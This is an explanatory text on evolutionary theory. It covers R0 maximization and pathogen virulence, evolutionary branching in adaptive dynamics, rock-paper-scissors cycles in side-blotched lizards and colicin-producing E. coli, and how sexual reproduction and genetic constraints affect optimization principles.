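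A pathogen that must alternate between two hosts is an exception. For a disease that mosquitoes carry from person to person, and never from person to person directly or from mosquito to mosquito, the reproduction ratio is R0 multiplied by

√[(SA/S0A)(SB/S0B)],

where SA and SB are the densities of susceptible people and mosquitoes, and S0A and S0B are those densities before the disease arrives. Every strain needs both hosts in turn, so only the product of the two densities matters, and evolution maximizes R0. Adding a second route, such as transmission from an infected mosquito to its offspring, generally destroys this property.

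Whether evolution still maximizes R0 when hosts differ depends on how they differ. If some hosts are just easier to infect, and this does not depend on the pathogen's evolving traits, the only variable is a weighted total of susceptible hosts, and evolution still maximizes R0. If a strain's virulence differs between two kinds of host, as it may between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, the density of each kind is a separate variable. When new infections from both kinds spread in the same way across the population, the ESS lies between the values that would be best in each kind alone. An optimization principle may still exist in this case if a single quantity, such as the overall risk of infection, determines both densities. This reasoning generally fails if the pathogen spreads more readily within each kind of host than between them.

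In a spatially structured population, a pathogen infects mainly its host's neighbours. A highly transmissible strain soon uses up the susceptible hosts around it, so two strains in the same population experience different local densities of these hosts. Describing the environment may then take many variables. Selection usually favours milder strains when nearby infections are closely related, though a mixture of local and long-distance transmission can reverse this.

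Population size also matters in recent theory that does not start from R0 maximization. *Prevalence and the rate of antigenic evolution are jointly determined* (2026) treats R0 as given and finds that the optimal virulence depends on R0, the hosts' birth rate and the relative duration of infection. When hosts reproduce quickly enough to replace those that die, maximum virulence is optimal at any R0. At lower birth rates, the optimum varies. With a birth rate of 1 and a relative duration of 0.6, in the model's units, the optimum is maximum virulence for R0 below 1.4, intermediate virulence between 1.4 and 3, and no virulence above 3. An optimum of this kind is not necessarily an ESS.

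### Evidence from epidemics and experiments

The best-known test case is the myxoma virus, which people released in Australia around 1950 to kill rabbits. Researchers sort its strains into five grades, from I (most virulent) to V (least virulent). The virus began at grade I, soon became milder, and stayed at roughly grade III from 1958 to 1980.

Roy Anderson and Robert May analysed these data in 1982. They used an estimated link between virulence and recovery, γ = −0.032 − 0.0129 ln α per day, and kept transmission constant at an arbitrary value, βS0 = 0.2 per day. In their formula, R0 is highest at α = 0.0129 per day, whatever the value of βS0. A strain with that virulence would kill about a third of infected rabbits if they died of nothing else. The strains present between 1975 and 1981 were more virulent. In 1987, Eduardo Massad added a measured relationship between virulence and transmission,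 which brought the virulence that maximizes R0 closer to that of the observed strains. Lion and Metz reanalysed the data with a constant recovery rate of 0.02 per day and found little change, which suggests that the link between virulence and transmission matters most.

But the agreement did not last. The rabbits evolved resistance, and from 1980 virulence rose again. Lion and Metz attribute the change to a second environmental variable, which arose because the rabbits now differed in resistance. If they are right, maximizing R0 explains at most the first few decades of the virus's evolution.

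Christophe Fraser and colleagues reported in 2007 that, in two groups of HIV patients, the average amount of virus in the blood during the long middle stage of infection was close to the value that maximizes R0. The data came from 1982 to 1993, when people had already changed their behaviour because of the epidemic, so Lion and Metz think the study estimated the reproduction ratio in the environment of the time, not R0. Any ESS maximizes that ratio in its own environment. Finding a pathogen at the maximum therefore suggests that it has reached an ESS, or is keeping up with a moving one, but does not distinguish between the competing models.

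The trade-off itself has broader support. Visher and colleagues cite studies of seven pairs of host and pathogen in which R0 peaks at intermediate virulence. Besides myxoma and HIV, these include malaria in humans, Marek's disease in chickens, and parasites of water fleas, monarch butterflies and house finches. Such a peak does not show that evolution leads to it, because a trade-off of this shape also gives an intermediate ESS in many models where R0 maximization fails. For viruses that recently passed from animals to humans, comparisons across species link very high virulence to a lower R0. The trade-off also predicts a lower R0 at very low virulence, but the comparisons do not show this, possibly because nobody notices mild viruses that infect only a few people.

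In bacteria infected with the virus lambda, a high density of susceptible hosts at the start of an epidemic selected for higher virulence. Theory predicts this even when selection eventually maximizes R0. In the model where crowding lowers births, with S0 = 4, strain A has an R0 of 6 and strain B an R0 of 4. Yet infections with B at first increase at a rate of 18, against 10 for A. B's infections grow faster until the density of susceptible hosts, S, falls to 1.33, and below that A's grow faster. In separate experiments on structured populations, including viruses of bacteria and of a moth, selection favoured less transmissible strains, as the spatial models predict.

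When a bacterial eye disease spread through house finches, milder strains at first travelled fastest because sicker birds moved less. More virulent strains later replaced the milder ones, and virulence kept rising as the birds evolved resistance.

### R0 as a first approximation

R0 is still defensible because it is simple to calculate and shows why a pathogen might evolve to harm its host. Visher and colleagues still present its maximization as the result of simple models, but warn that predictions depend on the stage of an epidemic and the structure of the host population. Even Lion and Metz grant that it has "great didactic power", and leave open how to recognize diseases for which an approximate optimization principle is good enough.

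They do give a partial answer for cases where the feedback changes only the duration of infection. If the death rate from other causes changes by a small amount Δ, the ESS virulence changes by about

Δ × β/[|β″|(μ + α + γ)²],

where β″ measures how sharply the trade-off curve bends at the ESS. The sharper the bend, the smaller the error from using R0. In the earlier example, reducing the rate at which infections end from 1 to 0.7 lowered the ESS from 1 to 0.7. With the trade-off β = 8α/(1 + α), which bends twice as sharply at α = 1, the ESS would fall only to 0.84. The measured trade-off for myxoma bends strongly, which may be why R0 did fairly well before resistance spread.

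The approximation can't be relied on when a population splits into several strains, and its accuracy is hard to judge from a model's general form. Lion and Metz mention two similar models of pathogens in periodically changing environments, one in which maximizing R0 gives the right answer and another in which the pathogen population diversifies. They also warn against using the current ESS to predict the effect of a treatment or vaccine, since a large treatment or vaccination programme changes the environment in which new mutants compete.

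## Evolutionary branching: selection that leads to a fitness minimum

In the model of partial cross-immunity, a pathogen population first evolves towards a single level of virulence and then splits into a virulent strain and a milder one. The split doesn't require any change in outside conditions. As a population approaches certain trait values, it creates an environment in which every slightly different type does better than the resident. Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (1998), in *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching of the evolutionary tree*, showed how to recognize such values in advance and called the splitting *evolutionary branching*.

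### Two tests where the selection gradient is zero

Write s(y,x) for the invasion fitness of a mutant with trait value y among residents with trait value x. The *selection gradient* D(x) is the slope of this function as the mutant's trait changes, measured at the resident's own trait value:

D(x) = ∂s(y,x)/∂y at y = x.

If D is positive, mutants with a slightly higher trait value can invade and those with a slightly lower one cannot, and the reverse is true if D is negative. A mutant that invades usually also replaces the resident, because the resident declines once it is rare. The trait therefore moves in the direction of the gradient until it is close to a value x* where D is zero.

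Two separate properties determine what happens at x*. The first is whether selection leads to x* from nearby values, which it does if D is positive just below x* and negative just above it. The second is whether mutants can invade a population already at x*. Since the slope of mutant fitness is zero there, this depends on the curvature. No nearby mutant can invade if mutant fitness has a peak at x*, but all of them can if it has a trough.

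Both tests use second derivatives of s at x*: Cy, taken with respect to the mutant's trait, and Cx, taken with respect to the resident's trait. Selection leads to x* if Cx > Cy, and mutants can invade there if Cy > 0. These conditions are independent, so all four combinations can occur.

| | Nearby mutants cannot invade x* | Nearby mutants can invade x* |
|---|---|---|
| Selection leads to x* | Evolution ends there | Branching point |
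| Selection leads away from x* | An ESS that gradual evolution does not reach | Evolution moves away |

The definition of an ESS covers only the second test. Gyllenberg and colleagues remark that the first "should have been" part of it, because an ESS that evolution cannot reach is useless as a prediction.

### A worked example with competition

Suppose a bird's trait is the size of its beak, and birds with similar beaks compete for similar seeds. Let K(x) be the number of birds that the habitat can support if all have trait value x, and let a(y − x) be the strength of competition between types y and x relative to competition within a type. A resident population settles at K(x), and a rare mutant has invasion fitness

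s(y,x) = 1 − a(y − x)K(x)/K(y).

Let both functions be bell-shaped (Gaussian), with width 1 for competition and width 2 for seed supply, so that a(d) = e^(−d²/2) and K(x) = K0·e^(−x²/8). All calculations for this model are illustrations that use these formulas.

The selection gradient is D(x) = −x/4, so selection pushes the trait towards 0 from both sides. The next table gives the invasion fitness of mutants that differ from the resident by 0.1.

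| Resident's trait value | Mutant 0.1 lower | Mutant 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.052 | −0.047 |
| 1 | +0.028 | −0.021 |
| 0 | +0.004 | +0.004 |

When the residents have a trait value of 2 or 1, only the mutant with the lower value can invade. When they have a value of 0, both mutants can. Mutants that differ more from the residents at 0 do even better, and one at 1 has an invasion fitness of 0.31. This mutant faces only 61% of the competition that the residents face from one another. That more than makes up for the habitat supporting only 88% as many birds with trait value 1 as with trait value 0.

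The curvature Cy at 0 is 1/(width of competition)² − 1/(width of the seed supply)², which here is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. Mutants can invade at 0 whenever competition is narrower than the seed supply. Selection leads to 0 whether competition is narrower or wider, because the width of competition does not appear in the selection gradient. If that width were 3 instead of 1, a mutant at 1 would have a fitness of −0.07 among residents at 0, and evolution would end there. For other smooth curves that peak in the same places, mutants can invade at 0 when the competition curve bends more sharply at its peak than the seed supply curve does, with both scaled to a height of 1.

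### Why branching rules out an optimization principle

At a branching point, Cx > Cy > 0. Because Cx is positive, the type at x* can also invade populations of slightly different types. In the example, a mutant at 1 grows at a rate of 0.31 among residents at 0, and a mutant at 0 grows at 0.46 among residents at 1. As with the sex ratio, no optimization principle can rank two types that invade each other.

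Evolution does not maximize K(x) here, although K rises with every replacement on the way to 0. A type at 1 can invade a population at 0 despite having a lower K. A biologist who had followed the population only as far as 0 might mistake K for an optimization principle.

When there is an optimization principle ψ, the two tests always agree. For example, if invasion fitness is ψ(y) − ψ(x), then Cx = −Cy, so both tests check whether ψ has a peak at x*. Selection leads toward peaks, where no nearby mutant can invade, and away from troughs.

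A model can also lack an optimization principle and still not branch, as the sex ratio shows. Once half the young are sons, every mother does equally well, so mutant fitness is flat at x*, with no trough. Geritz and colleagues explain that branching requires mutant fitness to be a nonlinear function of the mutant's own trait. A mother's number of grandchildren is linear in the proportion of sons she produces, because it is a weighted average of what she would gain from sons and from daughters.

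### From one type to two

In the competition model, when trait values are positive, a type with a higher value than the resident can invade only if its value is more than 5/3 of the resident's. Suppose every mutation changes the trait by 0.1 and the population starts at 2. Each mutant closer to 0 replaces the resident until the trait reaches 0.2. A mutant at 0.1 can then invade, but it cannot eliminate the type at 0.2, because 0.2 is more than 5/3 of 0.1, so the population now contains both types.

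With smaller mutations, the population has to come closer to 0 before two types can coexist. If a model treats evolution as a smooth flow, with infinitely small steps, the region of coexistence shrinks to a point that the population never quite reaches. Geritz and colleagues point out that branching does not occur in such models.

Once two similar types coexist near a branching point, mutants between them decline and mutants outside them grow. For example, among residents with trait values of −0.2 and 0.2, a mutant at 0 declines at a rate of 0.014, while a mutant at 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.018 and drives out the type at 0.2. Repeated invasions like this move the two types apart, unless interbreeding or random losses in a small population prevent the split.

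Coexistence alone is not evidence of branching, because two types can also coexist for a while near a trait value where evolution ends. If the width of competition is 3, residents at −0.2 and 0.2 can invade each other, but a mutant at 0 can invade them both. Later mutants bring the population back to a single type.

With a competition width of 1, the two types stop moving apart at about −0.99 and 0.99, where the smaller supply of seeds farther out balances the advantage of avoiding competition. But each type is again at a fitness minimum, so either can branch again. Mutants at 0 and at 1.5 both have an invasion fitness of about 0.05.

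### Generalists and specialists

Geritz and colleagues followed repeated branching in a model of an organism that lives in three patches of equal size. Offspring land at random, survive according to how well their trait suits the patch, and then compete by lottery for a fixed number of places. The best trait values in the three patches are −d, 0 and d, and survival in each patch falls off from its best value as a bell curve of width σ.

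Selection always leads a single type to 0, a generalist that suits the middle patch best. Whether it can stay there depends on d/σ:

- If d/σ is below 1.22, the generalist resists invasion.
- Between 1.22 and 2.10, the generalist splits into two types. Each has one outer patch to itself, and they share the middle one.
- Above 2.10, the population first splits into a specialist on one outer patch and a relative generalist on the other two. Chance determines which outer patch gets the specialist. The generalist then splits again, which leaves one type adapted to each patch.

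The first threshold is the square root of 3/2, where the variance of the three best trait values equals σ². As in the competition model, branching begins when the range of opportunities is wider than the range one type can use well. With σ = 1 and d = 1, the number of rare mutants with trait value 0.5 among generalists shrinks by a factor of 0.96 each generation, while with d = 1.5 it grows by a factor of 1.06 (calculated here from the model).

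Three types can coexist and resist all nearby mutants from d/σ = 1.93 upwards, which is just below the second threshold. But between 1.93 and 2.10, a population that starts with one type and evolves by small steps ends with two types, because neither is at a fitness minimum. Only a large mutation or an immigrant could supply the third.

### The limit on the number of types

At a steady state, every coexisting type must have zero growth in the same environment. Suppose the environment affects growth through two variables, such as the levels of two nutrients. Each type has zero growth along a curve in the plane of nutrient levels. Two curves can cross at a point, where both types have zero growth, but a third curve would pass through that point only by coincidence. In general, each type adds an equation and each environmental variable adds an unknown, so n variables allow at most n types.

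Branching therefore requires at least two environmental variables. In the patch model, the level of competition in each patch is a separate variable, and the number of types cannot exceed the number of patches. Two types can coexist on two nutrients, so Rohr and Loeuille (2022) set the limit too low in *Effects of evolution on niche displacement and emergent population properties* when they put the maximum number of types strictly below the number of dimensions.

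The competition model has no such limit. Kisdi and Geritz (2016), in *Adaptive dynamics of saturated polymorphisms*, note that the feedback in models of this kind has infinitely many dimensions, because a mutant's prospects depend on the amount of competition at its own trait value. Describing the environment therefore takes a whole curve. Even so, infinitely many types would coexist only with a special choice of functions.

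Fluctuations can also add dimensions. If a type's growth depends on both predator density and its square, their averages are separate variables whenever predator density varies. However, Kisdi and Geritz expect real environments to contain many variables with only weak effects. These let additional types coexist only within a narrow range of trait values, and elsewhere a model with few variables is a good approximation.

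### When the population reaches the limit

When n types already coexist under n environmental variables, no further branching is possible. Kisdi and Geritz show that some properties of optimization models then return. The break-even conditions of the n types determine all n variables, so the direction of selection on each type depends only on the types' traits and on how growth depends on the environment. The two tests also agree again: a combination of types that resists invasion by similar mutants also attracts evolution from nearby, however fast each type evolves relative to the others. With fewer types than variables, convergence can depend on the types' relative rates of evolution.

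Their example is a pathogen whose virulence affects both its transmission and the risk that a predator catches the infected host. The two environmental variables are the densities of susceptible hosts and of predators. The predator may also eat a second prey species, which the pathogen does not infect. Since this second prey does not appear in the pathogen's growth rate, it cannot change the direction of selection on two coexisting strains, or the levels of virulence at which that selection stops. But it can determine whether evolution ever gets there:

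| Rate at which the predator catches the second prey | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | A single strain can branch and evolve into a stable pair |
| 0.5 | A single strain does not branch, but a population that starts with two strains can reach the stable pair |
| 1.25 | The stable pair is no longer possible; if two strains are present, the more virulent one becomes still more virulent until the milder one dies out |

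Even in the first case, the more virulent strain can die out on the way if the milder one evolves too fast.

Unlike in optimization models, evolution does not make the environment as bad as possible. At a stable pair in the pathogen example, the density of susceptible hosts is at a maximum with respect to one strain's virulence and at a minimum with respect to the other's, and the same is true of predator density. (The 2016 article attached this result to the wrong variable. The later correction makes no difference when, as here, growth always rises with one variable and falls with the other.)

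### Growth rate, abundance and resilience

Branching reduces competition, which might benefit the population as a whole. Rohr and Loeuille examined this for three properties: the growth rate in an uncrowded habitat, the abundance at which the population settles, and its resilience, which is how quickly it returns to that abundance after a small disturbance. The effect of selection on these properties before branching depends on what the trait influences.

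| The trait affects | Selection maximizes | Can the population branch? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the uncrowded growth rate | All three properties | No |
| The uncrowded growth rate and an individual's sensitivity to crowding | Abundance only | No |
| How strongly particular types compete with each other | In general, none of the three | Yes |

In the first two cases, other types crowd a mutant as much as its own type does, so the types have no separate niches and cannot coexist. Rohr and Loeuille think traits that affect only basic fertility or survival may belong to the first case. They place body size, which affects many interactions at once, in the third.

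Their example of the third case has asymmetric competition, in which individuals with higher trait values suffer less from competition with those with lower ones. The uncrowded growth rate is highest at a trait value of 0, but selection leads beyond it. With the steeper of the two competitive advantages they studied, the population reaches a branching point at 1.2. According to their formulas, the uncrowded growth rate, abundance and resilience there are each 49% of their highest values for a single type. Selection on a population that started at 0 would therefore roughly halve all three before the population branched.

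After the split, total abundance and resilience rise as the two types diverge, but neither reaches the highest value possible with two types. The two types' growth rates move apart, while their average stays about the same. These are numerical results for one set of parameters.

The bird example gives a similar result after branching but not before it. Because birds with larger and smaller beaks compete equally strongly with each other, selection raises abundance all the way to the branching point, an exception Rohr and Loeuille allow for. After the split, total abundance rises from K0 to 1.55K0 when the types reach −0.99 and 0.99. It would be slightly higher, 1.58K0, at −1.16 and 1.16. Selection does not take them that far because a mutant farther out would suffer the full loss from the poorer food supply, while the other type would get part of the benefit of reduced competition.

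### Evidence from bacteria

The best-known experimental candidates for branching are cultures of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* that feed on a mixture of glucose and acetate. The bacteria use the glucose first and then switch to acetate. In 2004, Maren Friesen and colleagues reported that populations descended from a single strain had split into two coexisting types that differ in how they switch. In 2013, Matthew Herron and Michael Doebeli reported that many of the same genes had changed in all three such populations they studied, sometimes at the same position in the DNA.

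The same outcome occurred repeatedly, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The food supply also fits the theory, since the bacteria consume two resources and so change at least two environmental variables.

But these findings do not show that selection first led the population to a fitness minimum. A single mutation with a large effect on metabolism could have produced a second type able to coexist with the first from the start. This can happen in the patch model when d/σ is between 1.93 and 2.10, where a third type can persist although small mutations would never produce it.

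Bacteria survive freezing, so researchers could run a more direct test by reviving the population from just before the split and adding rare mutants that switch to acetate slightly sooner or slightly later than the resident. If the population was at a branching point, both kinds of mutant should increase. Samples from after the split should then show the two types moving apart in several small steps.

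## Cyclic dominance in lizards and bacteria

Branching rules out an optimization principle because two types can each invade the other. A principle can also fail when no pair of types does this, if three types displace one another in a circle, as the algae in the pond did. If B displaces A, C displaces B and A displaces C, a function ψ of the traits that rose with every replacement would have to satisfy

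ψ(A) < ψ(B) < ψ(C) < ψ(A),

which is impossible.

In such a circle, whether all three types survive depends on how fast each type grows and declines. Suppose each type grows at rate w among residents it can displace and declines at rate l among residents that displace it. With w = 0.1 and l = 0.2 (illustrative numbers), a type that declines for 50 generations falls to about 1/22,000 of its earlier numbers and then needs 100 generations to recover. The next type declines throughout those 100 generations, so it falls much further. The swings grow until one type dies out, and then one of the remaining two displaces the other. If w is larger than l, the swings shrink and the population settles at a mixture of all three. Sinervo and Calsbeek (2006), in *The Developmental, Physiological, Neural and Genetical Causes and Consequences of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, describe these outcomes as outward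 and inward spirals. They attribute outward spirals to advantages of being common and inward spirals to advantages of being rare.

### Three kinds of male lizard

Male side-blotched lizards (*Uta stansburiana*) have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories with many females. Blue males hold smaller territories and guard their mates. Yellow males hold no territory, but they look like females and sneak into other males' territories to mate. Orange males take females from blue males, but their territories are too large to guard against yellow males. Blue males keep yellow males away from their mates.

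For *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (1996), Sinervo and Lively followed a lizard population on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop in California from 1990 to 1995. From 1991 on, they mapped the home ranges of 62 to 127 males and 106 to 189 females each year. They estimated a male's mating success as the number of females he had to himself, plus his share of the females whose ranges overlapped with those of several males. Blue males were common in 1991, orange males in 1992, yellow males in 1993 and 1994, and blue males again in 1995. These lizards mature in one year, so the changes took only a few generations.

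The study is now a standard teaching example. Hilbe (2025), in *An introduction to evolutionary game theory*, begins with it and reproduces the original measurements, which include the effect of each neighbour on a male's success:

| Replacement | Females gained or lost per neighbour of the other colour |
|---|---|
| Orange displaces blue | Blue males lost 0.11 (1992); orange males gained 1.10 (1993) |
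| Yellow displaces orange | Yellow males gained 0.23 of their own and a share of 0.54 (1992); orange males lost a share of 0.55 (1995) |
| Blue displaces yellow | Blue males gained a share of 0.25 |

The feedback acts through the shares of the three colours among a male's neighbours. Only two of these shares can vary independently, because the three add up to 1. More orange neighbours help yellow males and harm blue ones, while more yellow neighbours help blue males and harm orange ones.

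This pattern could not arise if every type of male did better as a single measure of environmental quality rose. Orange males spread among blue males and decline among yellow ones, so a blue population would have to create a better environment than a yellow one. But blue males hold steady among themselves and spread among yellow males, so the yellow population would have to create the better environment.

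### Cycle or weather?

The six years of data contain only one turn of the cycle, and changes in the weather could have produced the same sequence. The neighbour effects are better evidence, because they come from comparing males that lived through the same weather. But males with different neighbours may also have lived on better or worse ground.

A stronger test is to start several populations at different points in the cycle. The same colour should increase in all of them if weather alone drives the change, but if interactions between males drive it, which colour increases should depend on each population's starting mixture.

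*Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (Friedman, Magnani and colleagues, 2017) analysed such an experiment. In 1999, researchers stocked three other outcrops with the offspring of laboratory crosses. They chose the crosses so that the gene variant they associated with orange made up 52% of the total on one outcrop, the blue variant 44% on another and the yellow variant 56% on the third. Friedman and colleagues compared about 14 years of data from these outcrops with a longer record from the original population. They estimated how each colour's success depended on the mixture of colours, population density and the number of hours above 37.4°C in the previous summer.

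They concluded that the mixture of colours drives the oscillations, but that weather synchronized all four populations within ten generations. A biologist who saw only the later years might therefore have thought that weather caused the oscillations as well as their synchrony.

In their estimates, yellow still did best among orange males, blue among yellow and orange among blue. But each colour now did worst where it was itself common, so both of the rare colours could invade. Sinervo and Calsbeek call a game like this, in which any two types can invade each other, "apostatic". In a "true" rock-paper-scissors game, only one of the two rare types can invade the common type. There is still no optimization principle in the apostatic game, but the reason is mutual invasion, as with the sex ratio, rather than a cycle of one-way replacements.

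Friedman and colleagues suggest that the results differ because earlier work measured how many offspring a male sired, while theirs counted male offspring that survived to adulthood. Young males of the common colour may be less likely to survive, or females may prefer rare males.

The apostatic game would not keep cycling in constant conditions. With heat and density at their average levels, the mixture is estimated to settle at 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow within eight years, even from an extreme start. But in most years, heat and density shift the balance point so far that the population never reaches it. In this account, the interactions set the order in which the colours rise, and outside disturbances keep the oscillations going.

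### Two heritable types instead of three

These analyses assumed that three variants of one gene produce the three colours. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found only two variants, in a stretch of DNA that regulates a gene involved in making pigments and several hormones. All 44 orange males they tested had two copies of the "orange" variant. Among the others, 42 of 45 blue males and 16 of 20 yellow males had at least one copy of the "blue" variant.

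Blue and yellow males therefore seem to have the same genetic background. Corl and colleagues propose that a male with the blue variant becomes a yellow sneaker if he cannot acquire a territory. Biologists call this *plasticity*, the ability of one set of genes to produce different forms in different circumstances. Some yellow males turn blue late in the season, typically when a territory becomes free. Fourteen years of field surveys also fit the proposal, since blue and yellow males rose and fell in frequency together. If each colour had its own variant, an increase in one should usually have made both others less common.

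An optimization principle ranks heritable types. If blue and yellow males do not differ genetically, selection cannot replace one with the other, and a circle of three replacements no longer describes their evolution. Only the balance between the two variants can change. In the new models, each variant can invade a population of the other as long as the proportion of yellow males is within a suitable range. The three behaviours still beat one another in a circle, but mutual invasion again prevents a ranking of heritable types.

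The number of each colour can still oscillate. One version of the two-variant model has a cycle of six generations, much closer to the roughly five years observed in nature than the three-variant model's 44 generations. Plasticity also helps the colours persist. In simulated populations of 100, the three-variant model lost at least one variant within 1,000 generations in 91% of trials, compared with 3% for the two-variant model when 40% of the males with a blue variant became yellow.

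### Toxin, sensitivity and resistance in bacteria

Bacteria allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can keep outside conditions constant and make sure each type breeds true. Schreiber and Killingback (2013) list the lizard study alongside two studies of bacteria, by Benjamin Kerr and colleagues in 2002 and by Benjamin Kirkup and Margaret Riley in 2004.

Kerr's team used three strains of *Escherichia coli*. The first makes both colicin, a toxin that kills related bacteria, and a protein that protects its own cells from it. The second is sensitive to colicin. The third is resistant because a mutation has altered the membrane proteins through which colicin attacks. Those proteins also help the cell absorb nutrients, so resistant cells grow more slowly than sensitive ones. They still grow faster than the toxin producers, whose growth is slowed by the toxin genes.

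The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, the resistant strain outgrows the producer, and the producer kills the sensitive strain with colicin. In liquid culture, the resistant strain's growth over 24 hours, measured as the logarithm of its increase, was 0.59 times that of the sensitive strain and 1.91 times that of the producer. On plates, the figures were 0.73 and 1.90. The team did not calculate relative growth for the producer and the sensitive strain, but drops of colicin left clear patches in a layer of sensitive bacteria.

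The team then grew all three together for a week, or about 66 generations, with three replicates of each treatment. Every 24 hours they moved a sample to fresh food.

| Container | Method of transfer | Strains detectable at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed plate | One print on velvet, which kept the spatial pattern | All three |
| Shaken flask | A small volume of mixed liquid | Resistant only |
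| Disturbed plate | Several overlapping prints at different angles | Resistant only |

Bacteria on the disturbed and undisturbed plates grew on the same kind of surface. The only difference was that the daily transfer scrambled those on the disturbed plates, so growing on a surface rather than in liquid cannot by itself explain coexistence. Repeats with different starting patterns and proportions gave similar results.

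### Why one variable is not enough

The team's computer model lets us identify the feedback variables exactly. It uses a grid of 250 by 250 sites, each either empty or occupied by one cell. Strains fill empty sites in proportion to their numbers nearby, and cells die at random. In a well-mixed population, a strain's growth rate per cell is e − D, where e is the fraction of empty sites and D is the strain's death rate. In the main simulation, D was 0.333 for producers, 0.3125 for resistant cells and 0.25 + 0.75c for sensitive cells, where c is the fraction of sites that producers occupy.

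The environment therefore affects the strains through two variables, empty space and the density of producers. The next table gives each strain's growth rate in the environment set by each resident, calculated here from the model.

| | Set by sensitive (e = 0.25, c = 0) | Set by resistant (e = 0.3125, c = 0) | Set by producer (e = 0.333, c = 0.667) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 0 | +0.063 | −0.417 |
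| Resistant | −0.063 | 0 | +0.021 |
| Producer | −0.083 | −0.021 | 0 |

If only empty space mattered, the R* rule would apply again, and the sensitive strain would displace the other two because it can persist with the least empty space. But producers also change c, which harms sensitive cells and doesn't affect the others. The sensitive strain therefore does worst in the environment with the most empty space.

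The bottom-left entry of the table complicates the comparison with rock-paper-scissors. A few producers scattered among sensitive cells release too little toxin to offset the burden of making it, and they die out. Producers gain the advantage only when they occupy more than about 11% of the sites. In a well-mixed population, then, neither producers nor sensitive cells can invade the other when rare, and the cycle is complete only if enough producers are present at the start. In either case, the three strains cannot be ranked. A ranking would have to place the sensitive strain above the resistant strain, and the resistant strain above the producer. The sensitive strain would therefore rank above the producer, yet it cannot invade a population of producers.

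### What local interaction changes

Each pairwise contest has the same winner in a flask as on a plate, provided both competitors start in substantial numbers. But mixing in the flask lets producers poison sensitive cells everywhere, and the resistant strain then outgrows the producers. With the sensitive strain gone, nothing can displace the resistant strain, so the cycle stops.

On an undisturbed plate, strains replace one another only where their patches meet. Sensitive cells can advance into resistant patches in one place while producers destroy sensitive cells in another. Producers also benefit from growing in clumps. In the model, if just one of a sensitive cell's eight neighbours is a producer, the sensitive cell's death rate rises to 0.344, just above the producer's own, even when producers are rare on the grid as a whole.

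Photographs of the plates showed resistant patches advancing on producers and producers advancing on sensitive cells. They could not show sensitive cells advancing on resistant ones, because patches of the two were about equally dense. The team inferred this third step from the fact that sensitive cells did not steadily decline.

The experiment ended after a week because new resistant mutants had begun to appear among the sensitive cells, so the evidence for longer coexistence comes from simulations. When interactions in the simulations were local, all three strains could persist for at least 10,000 turnovers of the grid. This happened across a substantial range of fitness disadvantages and toxin strengths, but not for every combination that kept dominance cyclic.

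Bacteria also swim, which mixes them even on a surface. *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games* (Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey, 2007) extended the theory to individuals that move. In its model, the three types coexist in moving spiral patterns when mobility is low, but above a threshold only one survives. Kirkup and Riley studied bacteria in live mice rather than laboratory dishes and also found that the three kinds of strain could displace one another in a cycle.

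### How common are such cycles?

Sinervo and Calsbeek concluded in 2006 that rock-paper-scissors dynamics "are common in nature", but Corl and colleagues wrote twenty years later that examples outside side-blotched lizards remain rare. The difference may be partly one of definition, because Sinervo and Calsbeek include apostatic games. One of their examples is a damselfly with three types of female. Males learn to search for the most common type and harass it most, so any rare type has an advantage.

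The evidence from other lizards is mixed. UC Santa Cruz reported that a second species has orange, white and yellow males that play the same three roles. But *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use*, a study of European common wall lizards, did not find that males of different colours differed in social and sexual behaviour or use of space. DNA near the same pigment gene influences colour in both wall lizards and side-blotched lizards, so a shared genetic basis for colour is not enough to infer a cycle.

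## Sex, large mutations and finite populations

Most evolutionary models treat offspring as clones of their parent, although an orange-throated lizard, for example, can father blue-throated sons. The models also assume that favourable mutations are rare and populations are very large, and the analysis of branching further assumes that each mutation has a small effect. Without these assumptions, the conclusions about optimization principles still largely hold, but predictions of branching are more likely to fail.

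### A rare allele in a sexual population

Most animals are diploid, meaning they have two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Variants of a gene are called *alleles*. An individual with two copies of the same allele is a *homozygote*, and one with two different alleles is a *heterozygote*.

Suppose every individual is AA and a mutant allele, a, appears. While it is rare, its carriers almost always mate with AA individuals, and half of their young are also Aa. If one gene copy in a thousand is a, about one individual in 500 is Aa but only one in a million is aa. The allele therefore multiplies like a clone of heterozygotes, and its invasion fitness is the heterozygote's growth rate. For hermaphrodites, Gyllenberg and colleagues calculate R0 as half the total number of offspring that an individual bears and fathers, because each offspring inherits a given allele with probability one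 half.

But a successful invasion does not always lead to replacement. In this illustrative example, crowding kills the same fraction of every genotype's young.

| Genotype | Uncrowded offspring | R0 among AA residents | R0 among aa residents | R0 once both alleles settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| Aa | **6** | **1.2** | **1.5** | **1.13** |
| aa | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.75 |

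If the three genotypes were clones, Aa would replace the other two, because uncrowded R0 is an optimization principle here. With random mating, each allele can invade a population of the other, and allele a settles at one third of all gene copies. Newborns are then 44% AA, 44% Aa and 11% aa. Heterozygotes do best but cannot take over, because only half the offspring of two heterozygotes are heterozygous. The standard real example is the human sickle-cell allele, which gives some protection against malaria when a person has one copy but causes a serious disease when they have two.

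### The streetcar argument

A further mutation can free the population from this trap. Suppose it produces a third allele, B, whose carriers have six offspring regardless of their other allele. In the mixed population, the number of copies of B grows by a factor of 1.13 per generation, and B spreads until nearly every individual has the best trait. Gene duplication can produce such an allele by putting A and a on the same chromosome, so that offspring inherit them together.

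In *Darwinian adaptation, population genetics and the streetcar theory of evolution*, Hammerstein (1996) compared evolution to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. Genetic constraints cause the temporary stops, and new mutations end them. He let several genes affect a trait and interact, and he let selection depend on how common each type is. Even so, a population at the final stop, where no further mutation can move it, must satisfy a condition on traits alone, such as being at a fitness maximum or an ESS.

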